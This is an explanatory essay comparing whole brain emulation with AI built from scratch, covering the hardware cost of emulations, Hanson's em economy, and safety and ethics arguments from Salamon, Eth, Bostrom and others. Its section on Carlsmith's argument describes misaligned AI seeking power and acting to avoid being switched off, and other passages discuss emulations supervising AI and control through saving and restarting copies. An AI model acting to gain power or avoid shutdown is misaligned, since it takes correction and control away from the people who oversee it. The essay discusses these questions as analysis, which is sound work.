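Since 2010, AI has moved towards the hardware-limited case. Companies train the largest systems they can afford, and more computing power has repeatedly brought better results. By this argument, that should make the change more gradual. But the argument leaves out the overhang that Eth and Davidson describe, in which the chips that trained a model are free to run many copies of it. Even if a company spends its whole budget on training the first human-level AI, it has a large workforce of AI copies as soon as the training ends. If better software can then speed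 up research without more chips, as it does in their model when r is above 1, a hardware-limited start won't keep the change gradual.

An emulation is made by scanning a brain with microscopes, without the training run that AI needs. A computer barely powerful enough to run one emulation will have no capacity to run more. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, emulation should therefore start more slowly than AI would.

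### What one emulation would cost in 2026

The LessWrong memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates what a human emulation would cost on present hardware, if somebody had the scan and the cell models. It is one author's rough estimate. Several inputs are guesses, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed arithmetic.

The memo's unit is Nvidia's H100, a chip used to train and run AI models, which rents for about $2 an hour. One emulation would need about 20,000 of them:

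20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour.

If the emulation thinks at human speed, $40,000 buys one hour of thought. At five times human speed, the same amount buys five hours, at $8,000 an hour. A highly skilled human worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much for the same amount of thinking.

Renting the hardware to run one emulation continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. If we count a year's rent as the price of an emulation, $1 million would buy about 0.003 of one, which is near the bottom of Sandberg's range for the hardware-limited case.

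The number of emulations would also be tiny. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All those chips together could run 2,000 emulations, and one per cent of the chips could run 20.

### Why memory sets the number of chips

A computer could simulate a brain by updating every synapse 10,000 times a second. The human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, so this would take more than 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Moving the data in and out of memory would be even harder. The memo's estimate is that the simulation would need 400,000 to 1,000,000 H100 GPUs.

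Nearly all of those updates would be unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. Between spikes, a synapse's state fades along a known curve, so the program can wait until the next spike and then calculate how far the state has faded. With this method and less precise numbers, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic.

They couldn't hold the brain, however. The program has to store where each synapse leads, how strong it is and what has recently happened to it, even while the synapse is idle. At 32 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up more than 5 petabytes. Less precise numbers reduce this to about 3.5. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so

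3.5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000 chips.

The memo's main estimate of about 20,000 chips rests on the optimistic assumption that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model. Without that assumption, the cost is roughly $80,000 an hour. If the entries that record learning need full precision, the total memory rises to 4.5 petabytes, or about 56,000 chips.

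In 2014 Sandberg expected the opposite, and he left storage out of his model because he thought there would very likely be enough of it many years before there was enough processing power. The findings of Zanichelli and colleagues support the memo instead.

Sandberg assumed that a project willing to run its emulation at a tenth of human speed would need only a tenth of the computing power. A slower emulation does less arithmetic per second, but it still has just as many synapses to store. Running it slowly becomes cheap only if engineers can move the data to slower, cheaper memory.

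### Why emulations could not run very fast

With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons. The simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of brain time. In the memo's design, every chip has to finish a step before any can begin the next. Updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, a step must take no more than 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for handling synapses and sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, so updating the neurons alone takes too long.

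Adding chips would speed up the emulation up to a point. Doubling them would halve the number of neurons on each and allow nearly twice the speed, at twice the hourly cost. But at a hundred times human speed, each step would have to take one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Real nerve signals often take a millisecond or more to travel between brain regions, so a better program might relax this limit, though not remove it, by letting distant chips exchange messages less often.

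Even five times human speed looks optimistic given the memo's figures. At human speed, with each neuron firing once a second, simulating the synapses would move about 11 petabytes of data a second in and out of memory. The 20,000 chips could move 60 petabytes a second in theory, but only 6 to 18 when the data is scattered, as it would be here. Five times human speed would require about 55 petabytes a second, or perhaps half that after deleting weak synapses. A cost near $40,000 per hour of thought is therefore more plausible than one near $8,000.

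*Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) assumed that the cost of running an emulation would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to ten million times human speed. At that rate, each 100-microsecond step of simulated time would have to be computed in 10 trillionths of a second, in which light travels 3 millimetres. It is difficult to see how anything like the present design, with thousands of separate chips, could come close to that speed. Hanson was describing hardware of the distant future, however, and he calculated a related limit: emulations running at 16 million times human speed could hold a normal conversation only with others within about a metre.

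### Cheaper hardware

Computing has closed gaps as large as this 200-fold one before. The table shows the cost of an hour of thought at human speed if prices halve every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil reports for computing, or every four years.

| Year | Halving every 16 months | Halving every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 2036 | about $220 | about $7,100 |
| 2048 | about $0.40 | about $880 |

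On the faster schedule, running an emulation would cost the same $200 as the skilled worker about ten years from now. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and by then the money needed to run one emulation in 2026 would pay for more than 90,000. The scan or the cell models would be the last ingredient to arrive, and the change would be sudden. On the slower schedule, a human emulation in 2048 would still cost more than four times as much as the worker, and people would have years to watch the price fall.

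The faster rate describes the price of calculations, but an emulation mostly needs memory, so the price of fast memory matters more than the usual measures of processor speed. Electricity is another obstacle. At about 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s use 14 megawatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is $1,400 an hour, so even free chips wouldn't bring the cost of running the emulation at human speed down to $200 an hour. Sandberg found that most of his first emulations would use much more power than a brain, and in some scenarios more than the world's current electricity production.

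If computing power is the last requirement for emulation to be met, the change would be more gradual than an overnight breakthrough, but not necessarily slow by ordinary standards. If the price of computing halves every sixteen months, an emulation that can compete with a worker paid $200 an hour will be able to compete with one paid $20 an hour in under four and a half years.

### Simpler models of the brain

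The memo assumes fairly detailed neuron models, each with five compartments. Simpler models would reduce the number of chips only slightly, because synapses take up nearly all of the memory. They would increase speed, because calculating neurons takes most of the time in each step. If each neuron took a tenth as much computation, that part of the step would take only about 1 microsecond, and memory traffic and messages would limit the speed instead.

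To use fewer chips, engineers have to store fewer synapses or record less about each one. Synapses vary greatly in strength, and the memo suggests that deleting the weakest 50 to 90 per cent might reduce the computer memory needed 2- to 10-fold. An emulation might still hold a good conversation afterwards but have lost skills or memories it seldom used, so a short test wouldn't show whether the deletion was safe.

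Software improvements of this kind can also make a hardware-limited change less smooth. Switching from updating every synapse at every step to updating synapses only when a spike arrives would cut the number of chips needed from several hundred thousand to a few tens of thousands. A few such discoveries in one year would have the same effect as a decade of falling chip prices.

### Distilling an emulation into a smaller network

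A more radical saving would be to stop simulating cells. In distillation, engineers record how a large model responds and train a smaller artificial neural network to respond in the same way. AI companies already do this to make cheaper versions of their models. A firm could train a small network on the responses of an emulated contract lawyer, then use that network instead of the emulation.

In 2020 the researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ calculations per second are probably enough to perform the brain's tasks, hundreds of times fewer than even the memo's efficient simulation of cells needs. Ordinary neural networks also suit AI chips much better than brain simulations do. A single H100 chip can perform close to 10¹⁵ calculations per second on the kind of arithmetic these networks use, so if Carlsmith's estimate is right, an hour of thought might cost only a few dollars.

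But his figure covers only arithmetic, and emulation is expensive because of the memory it needs. To cost no more than a $200-an-hour worker while running at human speed, the distilled lawyer would have to fit on 100 chips, which together hold 8 terabytes, or one byte for every 21 synapses in the original brain. That may be enough, since much of the brain handles functions that a software lawyer doesn't need, such as breathing and balance, but nobody knows how much of the person's knowledge and judgement would survive.

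Carlsmith's estimate also doesn't show how to find the smaller network. If engineers can train separate networks to imitate separate brain regions, those networks can learn from every spike. If they have to treat the brain as a whole and train a network only on what the emulation says and does, it will learn much less from each hour. The memo guesses that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour fairly easily, but is much less confident about how their beliefs and memories develop over months. Engineers might have to run the original emulation through months or years of life to teach a network that.

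The expense might not stop firms. Running an emulation for a year at human speed costs about $350 million at 2026 prices, but if a firm sells a million copies of the lawyer distilled from it, that adds only $350 to the cost of each. By the 2025 report's definition, the distilled version would be a simulation of the lawyer rather than an emulation, but the difference may not matter to her clients.

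### What the costs do to Hanson's scenario

Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* quotes Hanson's definition of the "age of em" as the era after emulations become cheap enough to displace humans from almost all jobs. That era couldn't begin at 2026 prices, even if the scans and cell models were ready. The lender in his story wouldn't pay for a second contract lawyer, because a copy earning $200 an hour couldn't repay a loan for hardware costing $40,000 an hour. The economy wouldn't grow much faster either, because each additional worker would need roughly 20,000 chips, which would cost far more than her work was worth.

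His more exotic examples are the least practical on present hardware. In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the survivor remembers a day with only two hours of work. By the memo's figures, those 2,000 hours of plumbing would cost $80 million and occupy 20 million chips, about half of the world's supply at the end of 2026. Hanson also expected emulations who were no longer useful to retire at a thousandth of their working speed, which he thought would cost very little, but on present hardware their synapses would take up as much memory as before.

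This shows that Hanson's conclusions depend on the cost of emulation, but it doesn't refute him. He placed emulation within roughly a century and chose to describe the world after the transition had settled down. If better hardware, simpler models and distillation together reduce the cost a few hundredfold, the lender's offer makes sense again, and copying can push wages down as he described. The faster emulations would take longer to become practical again, because cheaper chips alone don't shorten the time a message takes to travel between them.

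Emulations would also have to compete with AI. According to the memo, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. Having such a model write a 2,000-word document costs a few cents in fees, while an emulation that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000. Nobody would pay for the emulation's document unless the AI's were much worse. Emulations could find customers if AI remained unable to do whole jobs, or for work where people would pay for a particular human mind.

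A long pause in AI development could create the conditions Hanson's scenario requires. Emulations would not have to compete with cheap, capable AI, and if chips and memory kept improving during the pause, thousands of copies might be affordable as soon as the first one worked. But AI companies now buy a large share of the most advanced chips, and a pause that reduced their orders could slow the improvement in hardware. Fewer computers would then be available to run the first emulations, so their number would grow more gradually.

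## Which route is safer

The high price of early emulations would limit their effect on the economy, but not necessarily their danger. An AI company might pay $40,000 an hour for a mind it trusted to help design superintelligent AI, if it trusted no cheaper one. People who prefer emulation for safety usually imagine such a mind. Their opponents doubt that the emulation or the people running it would deserve this trust.

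### What an emulation starts with

An AI built from scratch has whatever goals its training gives it, and its makers may not know what those are. An emulation of a person starts with that person's goals and already knows what people mean by fairness or happiness, so nobody has to define the words for it. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) considers writing such definitions for an AI an enormous task and thinks developing emulation safely would be fairly easy by comparison.

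An emulated person's abilities would be familiar. Eth observes that the world already had seven billion human-level minds and none had taken it over, so one more is unlikely to do so at once. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen her for antisocial tendencies. The brain's tangled structure would also slow engineers trying to make her more intelligent, so people would have more time to stop a dangerous emulation than a dangerous AI.

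People could also choose whom to copy. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends someone of a suitable age with no brain injury or mental disorder. It also suggests copying a whole team of AI safety researchers in case one emulation behaves badly. Eth expects people to favour candidates more ethical than themselves, at least while the technology is new and the public is debating the choice. He grants that unethical people might find a way to get themselves copied, and that in an economy like Hanson's, profit would influence the choice more than virtue.

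An emulation would start with human motives, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls "a double-edged sword" because they include aggression and the desire for power. It adds that emulation needs only to be safer than the other ways of reaching human-level AI. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a fictional company that builds an emulation called Emma. Some observers in the story are reassured because humanity has mostly avoided catastrophe in teaching human values to human brains. Others recall what happened to less capable hominid species once humans appeared.

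All the evidence about human behavior comes from people who age, sleep and depend on others, so nobody knows how a decent person would behave if she could make a thousand copies of herself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an emulation may not be as moral as the person it came from, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different.

### Salamon and Shulman's three mechanisms

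In an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer start for human-level AI. Two years later, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon drew on work with Shulman to describe three ways emulations might help with the less humanlike AI that would follow them.

Emulation may be safer partly because people could prepare for it. Since emulations would have human psychology, people could decide beforehand whom to copy and design institutions in which behaving well is in an emulation's best interest. A government could test these rules on human volunteers years before the first emulation ran. Such preparation is much harder for an AI whose motives nobody knows yet.

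Emulations could also supervise later AI systems. If an AI thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, a human supervisor who looks away for twenty seconds misses more than half an hour of its thinking. An emulation running at the AI's speed who looks away for what feels to her like twenty seconds misses only twenty seconds of it. Her employer can also copy her to watch many systems at once.

The remaining mechanism affects how researchers would design AI. Fast emulations would have much more time to think for each unit of computing power. If chips double in power every sixteen months, a researcher running at a hundred times human speed would experience more than 130 years between doublings. That would give her a good reason to figure out how intelligence works instead of waiting for enough computing power to create it by brute force.

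In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon connected this with Yudkowsky's joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", according to which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If emulations sped up along with their computers, the drop would stop from their point of view. She also suggested that minds that might live for ever, and had already lived through one radical change, would take risks more seriously.

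Much of her case concerned races. She said the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If the leader in an AI race had a four-year lead and could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, it would have four thousand years of working time to design safety measures, and so less reason to cut corners.

The benefit depends on having a lot of hardware. Five times human speed was optimistic for the chips of 2026, and at that speed a four-year lead gives each emulated researcher only twenty years of work. Salamon thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but she called it an unstable state because emulated researchers would build AI unless somebody stopped the research permanently.

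### Copies that go wrong

These benefits depend on the copy thinking like the original. Bostrom writes in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that a cruder technique would probably come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind".

Preserving human values might take a more faithful copy of a brain than producing a useful worker would. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists this among his objections. For example, an emulated lawyer could still do her job well if the copying preserved her knowledge of contracts and her powers of concentration but damaged her conscience. Her clients might not notice the damage, because her conscience matters less to them.

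Eth expects minor mistakes to be tolerable because the brain withstands small disturbances. The brain does withstand scattered damage, such as the loss of a few cells, but an error in the rules by which synapses change would affect trillions of them in the same way, much as a drug does.

Engineers might also hide their errors unintentionally by training an artificial network to replace any part of the brain they didn't understand. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this weakens the reason for trusting an emulation, because it is easier to find a component that works than to find the one humans have. The emulation might behave just like a person for thirty seconds but gradually become more alien as it learned by inhuman rules, so a short interview wouldn't reveal the problem.

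*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) describes a workshop where Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk, warned about very capable emulations that aren't quite human. If making emulations less human brought some advantage, improving them could itself cause the runaway growth that people fear from AI.

### Who controls the copies

Even a perfect copy of a kind person could be dangerous, because whoever controls the computer can save her state when she is cooperative and restart her from there whenever she begins to object. Salamon noted that supervisors could test an emulation repeatedly, then give her a narrow role in which she would be more predictable than any human employee. But Salamon also noted that a dictator could use the same technique to keep his officials loyal, and thought moral objections might rule it out altogether.

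The dictator might also be the person copied. Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, which organised the 2019 workshop, raised the possibility that one bad actor could become all-powerful through emulation. Eth's point about seven billion people is less comforting here. Tyrants have always needed soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to obey. A tyrant who could fill these posts with copies of himself would have much less to fear from refusals, and Shulman's superorganisms would have nothing to fear from them.

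AI built from scratch carries this danger too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that even an AI that does what its owners intend could give them far more power than any present technology does, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. Solving the technical problem on either route would still leave the political problem of who holds that power.

Even if nobody seized power, competition could change what emulations care about. Hanson wrote in 1994 that fast, cheap copying might make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. One version of a worker might spend part of her income on friends and music, while another puts everything into making more copies of herself. If the second leaves 10 per cent more copies in each round, she will outnumber the first by more than a hundred to one after fifty rounds, even if nobody wants that outcome. Salamon also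 pointed to an essay by Bostrom about a later stage, in which designers can separate job skills from the other parts of a mind that normally come with them.

Biological humans could lose out too. Hanson expects some of them to live on investments in the emulation economy. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that this is too optimistic, because much cleverer emulations ought to find a way to take that income. It adds that if emulations aren't conscious, a world in which they replaced us would lack the experiences that make life worth living.

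### Hardware and computer security

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. They add, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully explains them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If scanning were the last technology to arrive, a few people might supply most of the copies.

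Eckersley and Sandberg's first conclusion is hard to combine with Salamon's case, because her thousandfold speed-up needs the large surplus of computing power that they would like to avoid. With that surplus, emulations could do thousands of years of safety research, but they could also upset the balance of power very quickly. Scarcer hardware would make their arrival gentler but leave them unable to do that much research, so a supporter of emulation can't claim both benefits in full.

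Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the danger to computer security. An emulation needs processing time to run. If people can enforce property rights in processing time, emulations can rent what they need and the transition is comparatively safe. If it is easy to steal, anyone who breaks into a data centre can use it to run a large number of emulated workers, and rival countries have a strong reason to attack first. Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Openness makes emulation safer if computers are secure but may make it more dangerous if they aren't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because they find some arguments that security is achievable.

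### Harm to the emulations

If an emulation can have experiences, some measures that protect other people could be cruel to her. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, by which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An emulation needs a computer, which its operator can switch off. Chomanski also quotes Sandberg, who writes that anyone with access to the system can erase or change her, or copy her without her knowledge. Small children are almost as dependent until they grow up, but an emulation with an adult's abilities might be in this position for her whole existence.

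Chomanski tests whether it would be right to create someone in that condition by imagining a genie that offers a man named Balthasar a child grown from a frozen embryo. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's personality and intelligence, or kill the child by pressing a button. In a world where everyone reliably acts justly, it is permissible for Balthasar to accept, because he will never misuse the device. In a world of selfish people who enjoy cruelty, accepting is plainly wrong. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so whether it is right to accept depends on how we can expect the people with power to behave.

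He concludes that protecting emulations is mainly a task for institutions, and that competing centres of authority would probably do it better than a single one. An emulation who can move between hosts is less vulnerable to any one of them. But the same freedom would make a dangerous emulation harder to contain, and every additional host is another place from which someone could steal a copy.

Chomanski also points out that nobody can ask an emulation's permission before she exists. The case is less clear for a copied adult than for an embryo, because the copy would remember agreeing to the scan. But a person who agrees to one faithful copy hasn't agreed to have that copy's motives adjusted or to have the copy restarted every morning.

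Failed copies would be worse off. Sandberg, quoted in MercatorNet, argues that if we may not end the life of a disturbed human, we may not switch off a disturbed emulation either. A project might therefore accumulate many emulated "patients". At 2026 prices, running one at human speed would cost about $350 million a year. Pausing them would be cheaper but would only postpone the decision. The company in the story of Emma plans to correct her faults through painstaking trial and error, which sounds much less acceptable if each failed attempt produces a person.

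### Two dangerous transitions

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raises an objection to developing emulation first that applies even if the first emulations are sane, free and well governed. AI is ultimately more powerful than emulation, so an emulated civilisation would probably go on to build it, and humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. If AI came first, people could still develop emulation later, after the greatest danger had passed.

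Some arithmetic shows what emulations would have to achieve. Let e be the risk of catastrophe when emulation arrives, and q the risk when AI follows. The total risk is

e + (1 − e) × q.

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a risk of 20 per cent. If the transition to emulations carries a risk of 5 per cent, emulation first is safer only if the risk from AI afterwards is below about 16 per cent, so the emulations have to reduce that risk by about a fifth. If the transition to emulations carries a risk of 15 per cent, they have to bring the risk from AI below 6 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous the first transition is and how much the emulations would help with the second.

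According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks developing emulations before AI might help in several ways. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the arrival of AI would be a less explosive change. An AI is probably easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability. The group that led in emulation might also extend its lead and develop AI with little disturbance from rivals.

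Other effects would make the second transition worse. Hanson's emulated economy would be much more competitive than ours, and Eth admits that firms racing to build AI might treat safeguards as luxuries. A slower first transition would give people more time to respond, but several groups would also be more likely to share power, which Bostrom considers a disadvantage. Bostrom is also less sure than Eth that emulations would be easy to predict. We know how people behave, but we know much less about how modified emulations would behave, and a carefully designed AI might be easier to understand than either.

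Eth replies that emulated researchers would be the best people to build safe AI. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. If a team of them couldn't build safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to. Emulations could also teach an AI human values by giving it feedback. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could give as much feedback in a day as a person could in nearly three years.

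This argument is convincing about the researchers' ability, but even a brilliant team may not get the time it needs if its employer is losing a race. Bostrom thinks emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but finds the overall effect unclear. Others doubt that emulation is a good starting point for AI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spoke at the 2019 workshop, called it a terrible way to develop AI that improves itself.

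### Why neuromorphic AI ranks last

Bostrom expects work on brain emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produces even a distorted human mind, and he considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three kinds. Engineers could build it by borrowing from the brain without fully understanding what they had made. He compares them to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers and so learns less than one who works them out.

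Eth agrees about neuromorphic AI, but he thinks emulation is safer than AI built from scratch. In his view, expected safety follows a J-shaped curve as systems become more similar to a human brain. It falls at first because a more brainlike system is messier and harder to align with values its makers choose, then rises steeply at the end because a mind very close to a human one already has human values.

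| Route | Can its makers give it the values they choose? | Human safeguards from the start | Eth's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI from scratch | Very hard | None | Second |
| Neuromorphic AI | Harder still, because the design is messier | Few or none | Least safe |
| Whole brain emulation | Perhaps hardest of all, but less necessary | Compassion and the other values of the person copied | Safest |

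The middle of the curve is so low because engineers could, for example, reproduce how the brain learns from rewards but leave out whatever makes people recoil from someone else's pain. The resulting machine might learn as flexibly as a person and have no reluctance to cause harm.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a 2017 argument against this ranking, which holds that brain-inspired designs are preferable because our knowledge of human drives would help us anticipate dangers and plan a good training programme. The review replies that such a system might lack the safeguards of an exact copy of a brain. Our knowledge of human drives also comes from observing whole human beings, so it is least reliable for designs that leave out parts of the brain.

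The way AI has developed weakens the other half of Bostrom's ranking. He hoped that people who built AI from scratch would understand it deeply and prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent. The makers of today's language models can't do that, because they train the models on examples instead of designing their behaviour step by step. Bostrom's objection to neuromorphic AI, that people could build it without understanding it, now also applies to the leading systems built from scratch.

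### The alignment problem

The danger from AI built from scratch doesn't depend on a machine that hates people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises, all of them about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
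4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that have large effects.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The fourth premise rests on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI that aims only to raise a company's profits can usually do more with extra money and computers, and can't pursue that aim if someone switches it off. Emulation mainly addresses the third premise, because a faithful copy would have human goals even if nobody knew how to specify them. It addresses the fourth less well, because people seek power too.

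### Values learned from human writing

Defenders of building AI from scratch can reply that language models already have much of what emulation is supposed to provide, because they learn from text that includes laws, novels and moral arguments. In 2017 Eth wondered how anyone could explain fairness to a machine. A language model can now discuss whether a will or a pay scale is fair, although nobody gave it a definition.

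However, a system can know what people value without acting on it, as a swindler understands honesty without being honest. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that it is fairly easy to train a model to answer as people do, but much harder to make it work inside as they do, so it may behave very differently from them in unfamiliar situations. A faithful emulation would have the advantage here, but its situation would be unfamiliar too, since no human has ever lived as software.

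Another reply is that developers can inspect an AI more easily than a brain. They can record every number inside a model, change one and run the model again. This is a great advantage over studying a living brain, but a smaller one over studying an emulation, which would also be software. Its operators could record every simulated neuron and repeat the same conversation with the emulated person a thousand times.

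AI still has some advantages. Researchers have spent years learning to link patterns inside language models to particular concepts, and nobody has had an emulation to study. Developers can also redesign a model to make it easier to read, whereas changing Jane's brain for that purpose would make it a worse copy. They can test a model in frightening situations with fewer moral doubts, though some remain if the model might have experiences. But researchers still can't look inside a large model and establish how it will behave in every situation.

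A faithful copy of a well-chosen person, running at human speed, would probably be easier to trust than an AI whose goals nobody knew how to check. But one such copy could do little to make AI safe. People would want many fast copies for that work, and each increase in number or speed makes the copies behave less like the human who was trusted. A less faithful copy might be no more trustworthy than neuromorphic AI, and testers might not discover this until they had run it for months.

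## Whether emulation should be brought forward

People who would trust an emulated person more than an AI can still disagree about whether to spend money on brain emulation now. The money might hardly change when emulation arrives, or it might instead speed up the arrival of a more dangerous kind of AI.

### Changing the order of inventions

Most proposals to fund emulation on safety grounds rely on differential technological development, Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 2040 and the protection against it in 2045. A grant that brings both forward by three years still leaves five years without protection, and those years start sooner. A grant that brings only the protection forward by six years makes it available in 2039, a year before the dangerous technology.

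Eth advises speeding up the safeguard instead of trying to slow the dangerous technology. Far fewer people work on safeguards, so each extra person makes a larger difference. Vested interests would oppose a slowdown, and if only the careful researchers agreed to stop, the work would be left to careless ones.

It can be hard to find research that helps safe AI without also helping dangerous AI. A participant in the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* had mostly given up decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, because its results seemed to help both equally. The participant guessed that emulation offered more chances for progress that helps only the safe side.

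### The 2009 poll and the 2011 report

In the 2009 poll that Salamon reported, most participants thought emulation would make the arrival of human-level AI safer, but that doesn't settle whether to speed up emulation. The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, held a two-day workshop on such questions after the 2011 Singularity Summit. The resulting report's best guess, as quoted in the discussion, was that "humanity should not accelerate WBE [whole brain emulation]-related tech". The report admitted that its method of collecting expert opinion had many shortcomings.

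The group gave humanity only a roughly 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI from scratch came first. But the deciding argument against bringing emulation forward was that work on it would, if anything, make superintelligence arrive sooner and leave fewer years to prepare.

A reader asked whether this reasoning also implied that humanity should not accelerate AI from scratch. The reply was that it did, and that Muehlhauser and Salamon had already recommended this. That position was consistent at the time, but it gives less guidance now that AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, because declining to fund emulation no longer delays AI much. The LessWrong memo estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. If that is right, the consideration that decided the question in 2011 matters much less now.

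### Faster and coarser emulation

Thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire in May 2023 to revisit the idea. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), many people had come to expect human-level AI much sooner than they once did, and some wondered whether a concerted effort could make emulation arrive in time to help. The organisers thought this could work only if human-level AI was not extremely close, the effort could greatly speed up emulation, and it created no new risks or ethical problems.

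Some speakers were very hopeful. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, but three years later nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain. He also thought a project could scan every synapse in a year for less than $100 million. That is about a thousandth of the cost of a first human connectome, based on a simple extrapolation from Schons's mouse estimate.

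The participants also drew up projects, some of them very cheap.

| Project | What the team would do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of scanning methods | Survey existing and speculative ways to image neurons, synapses and membrane proteins | $5,000–50,000 |
| Simple set of neurons | Copy the simplest living system that holds a memory, check that the memory survives, then try harder systems | $550,000 to just under $1 million |
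| Neural pretty-printer | Turn an artificial network into realistic-looking neurons, then see whether reconstruction software can recover it | $750,000 |
| Model including glial cells | Build a first model of how the brain's non-neuronal cells affect thinking | $3 million |
| Lo-fi mouse upload | Copy a mouse's lifetime of experience with machine learning | About $10 million |

The "lo-fi" project is the clearest attempt at a shortcut to emulation. Researchers would record video and sound throughout a mouse's life, then train an artificial network to become its virtual twin, constrained by what they know about mouse brain wiring. When the mouse was two, they would give it and its twin the same unfamiliar tests. They would also scan the real brain's wiring as a further check.

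This might produce a convincing emulated mouse without a full understanding of how the brain works, but a human copy made the same way would be hard to trust because so much of it would be a trained network.

Participants voted for their favourite projects, and the top three won $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Foresight Institute blames the field's lack of funding partly on funders who prefer short-term goals and partly on the Human Brain Project, a billion-dollar effort that damaged the credibility of brain simulation. Emulation would probably need a large organisation with a shared engineering goal, which does not suit academic science well.

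*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports on a follow-up meeting in Berkeley in May 2024. The meeting's title listed brain–computer interfaces, which connect living brains to computers, alongside emulation. These interfaces could be useful without anyone copying a whole brain.

### What has to go right

A grant for emulation reduces the danger from superintelligence only if all of these are true:

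- The money makes emulation arrive noticeably sooner.
- Emulation then arrives before superintelligence.
- Emulations remove more risk than they add.
- The research doesn't help somebody build neuromorphic AI first.

If the plan's four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the plan would have a 1 in 16 chance of working. *Superintelligence 27* gives a similar warning about brittle arguments in its notes on Bostrom's chapter. If the money doesn't change when emulation arrives, the donor has wasted it, but if it leads to neuromorphic AI, the donor has made the world more dangerous.

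The field is small, which is a reason to think more money would matter. It has fewer than 500 researchers and probably receives only tens of millions of dollars a year. By the memo's figures, $1 billion would be 10 to 50 times that. Neuroscience as a whole receives about $30 billion a year, mostly for research on disease. Estimates for basic neuroscience range from $0.5 billion to $4 billion, depending on what counts as basic.

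At current levels of funding, emulation is unlikely to come before superintelligence unless somebody pauses AI development. Spending on the scale of the AI industry's could change that forecast, but according to the memo, that much spending is unlikely before human-level AI arrives.

Emulation might not lower the risk even with a pause. In the online discussion of the 2011 report, one participant argued that making AI safe is much harder than making it powerful, so before emulation, safety researchers would need far more people and computers than everybody else. The same participant argued that whoever led in emulation could have thousands of years of thinking time and no strong reason to rush into building AI. Another replied that emulation would also speed up reckless researchers, and that a careful group was unlikely to be in the lead.

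### Partial brain emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* focuses on the danger that this research would help other AI projects. Long before researchers can emulate a whole brain, they will have partial emulations, which model some part or aspect of the brain that makes people capable. A very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron would count. Progress will come piece by piece because some cells, regions and timescales are much easier to model than others, and AI companies will quickly find uses for each piece.

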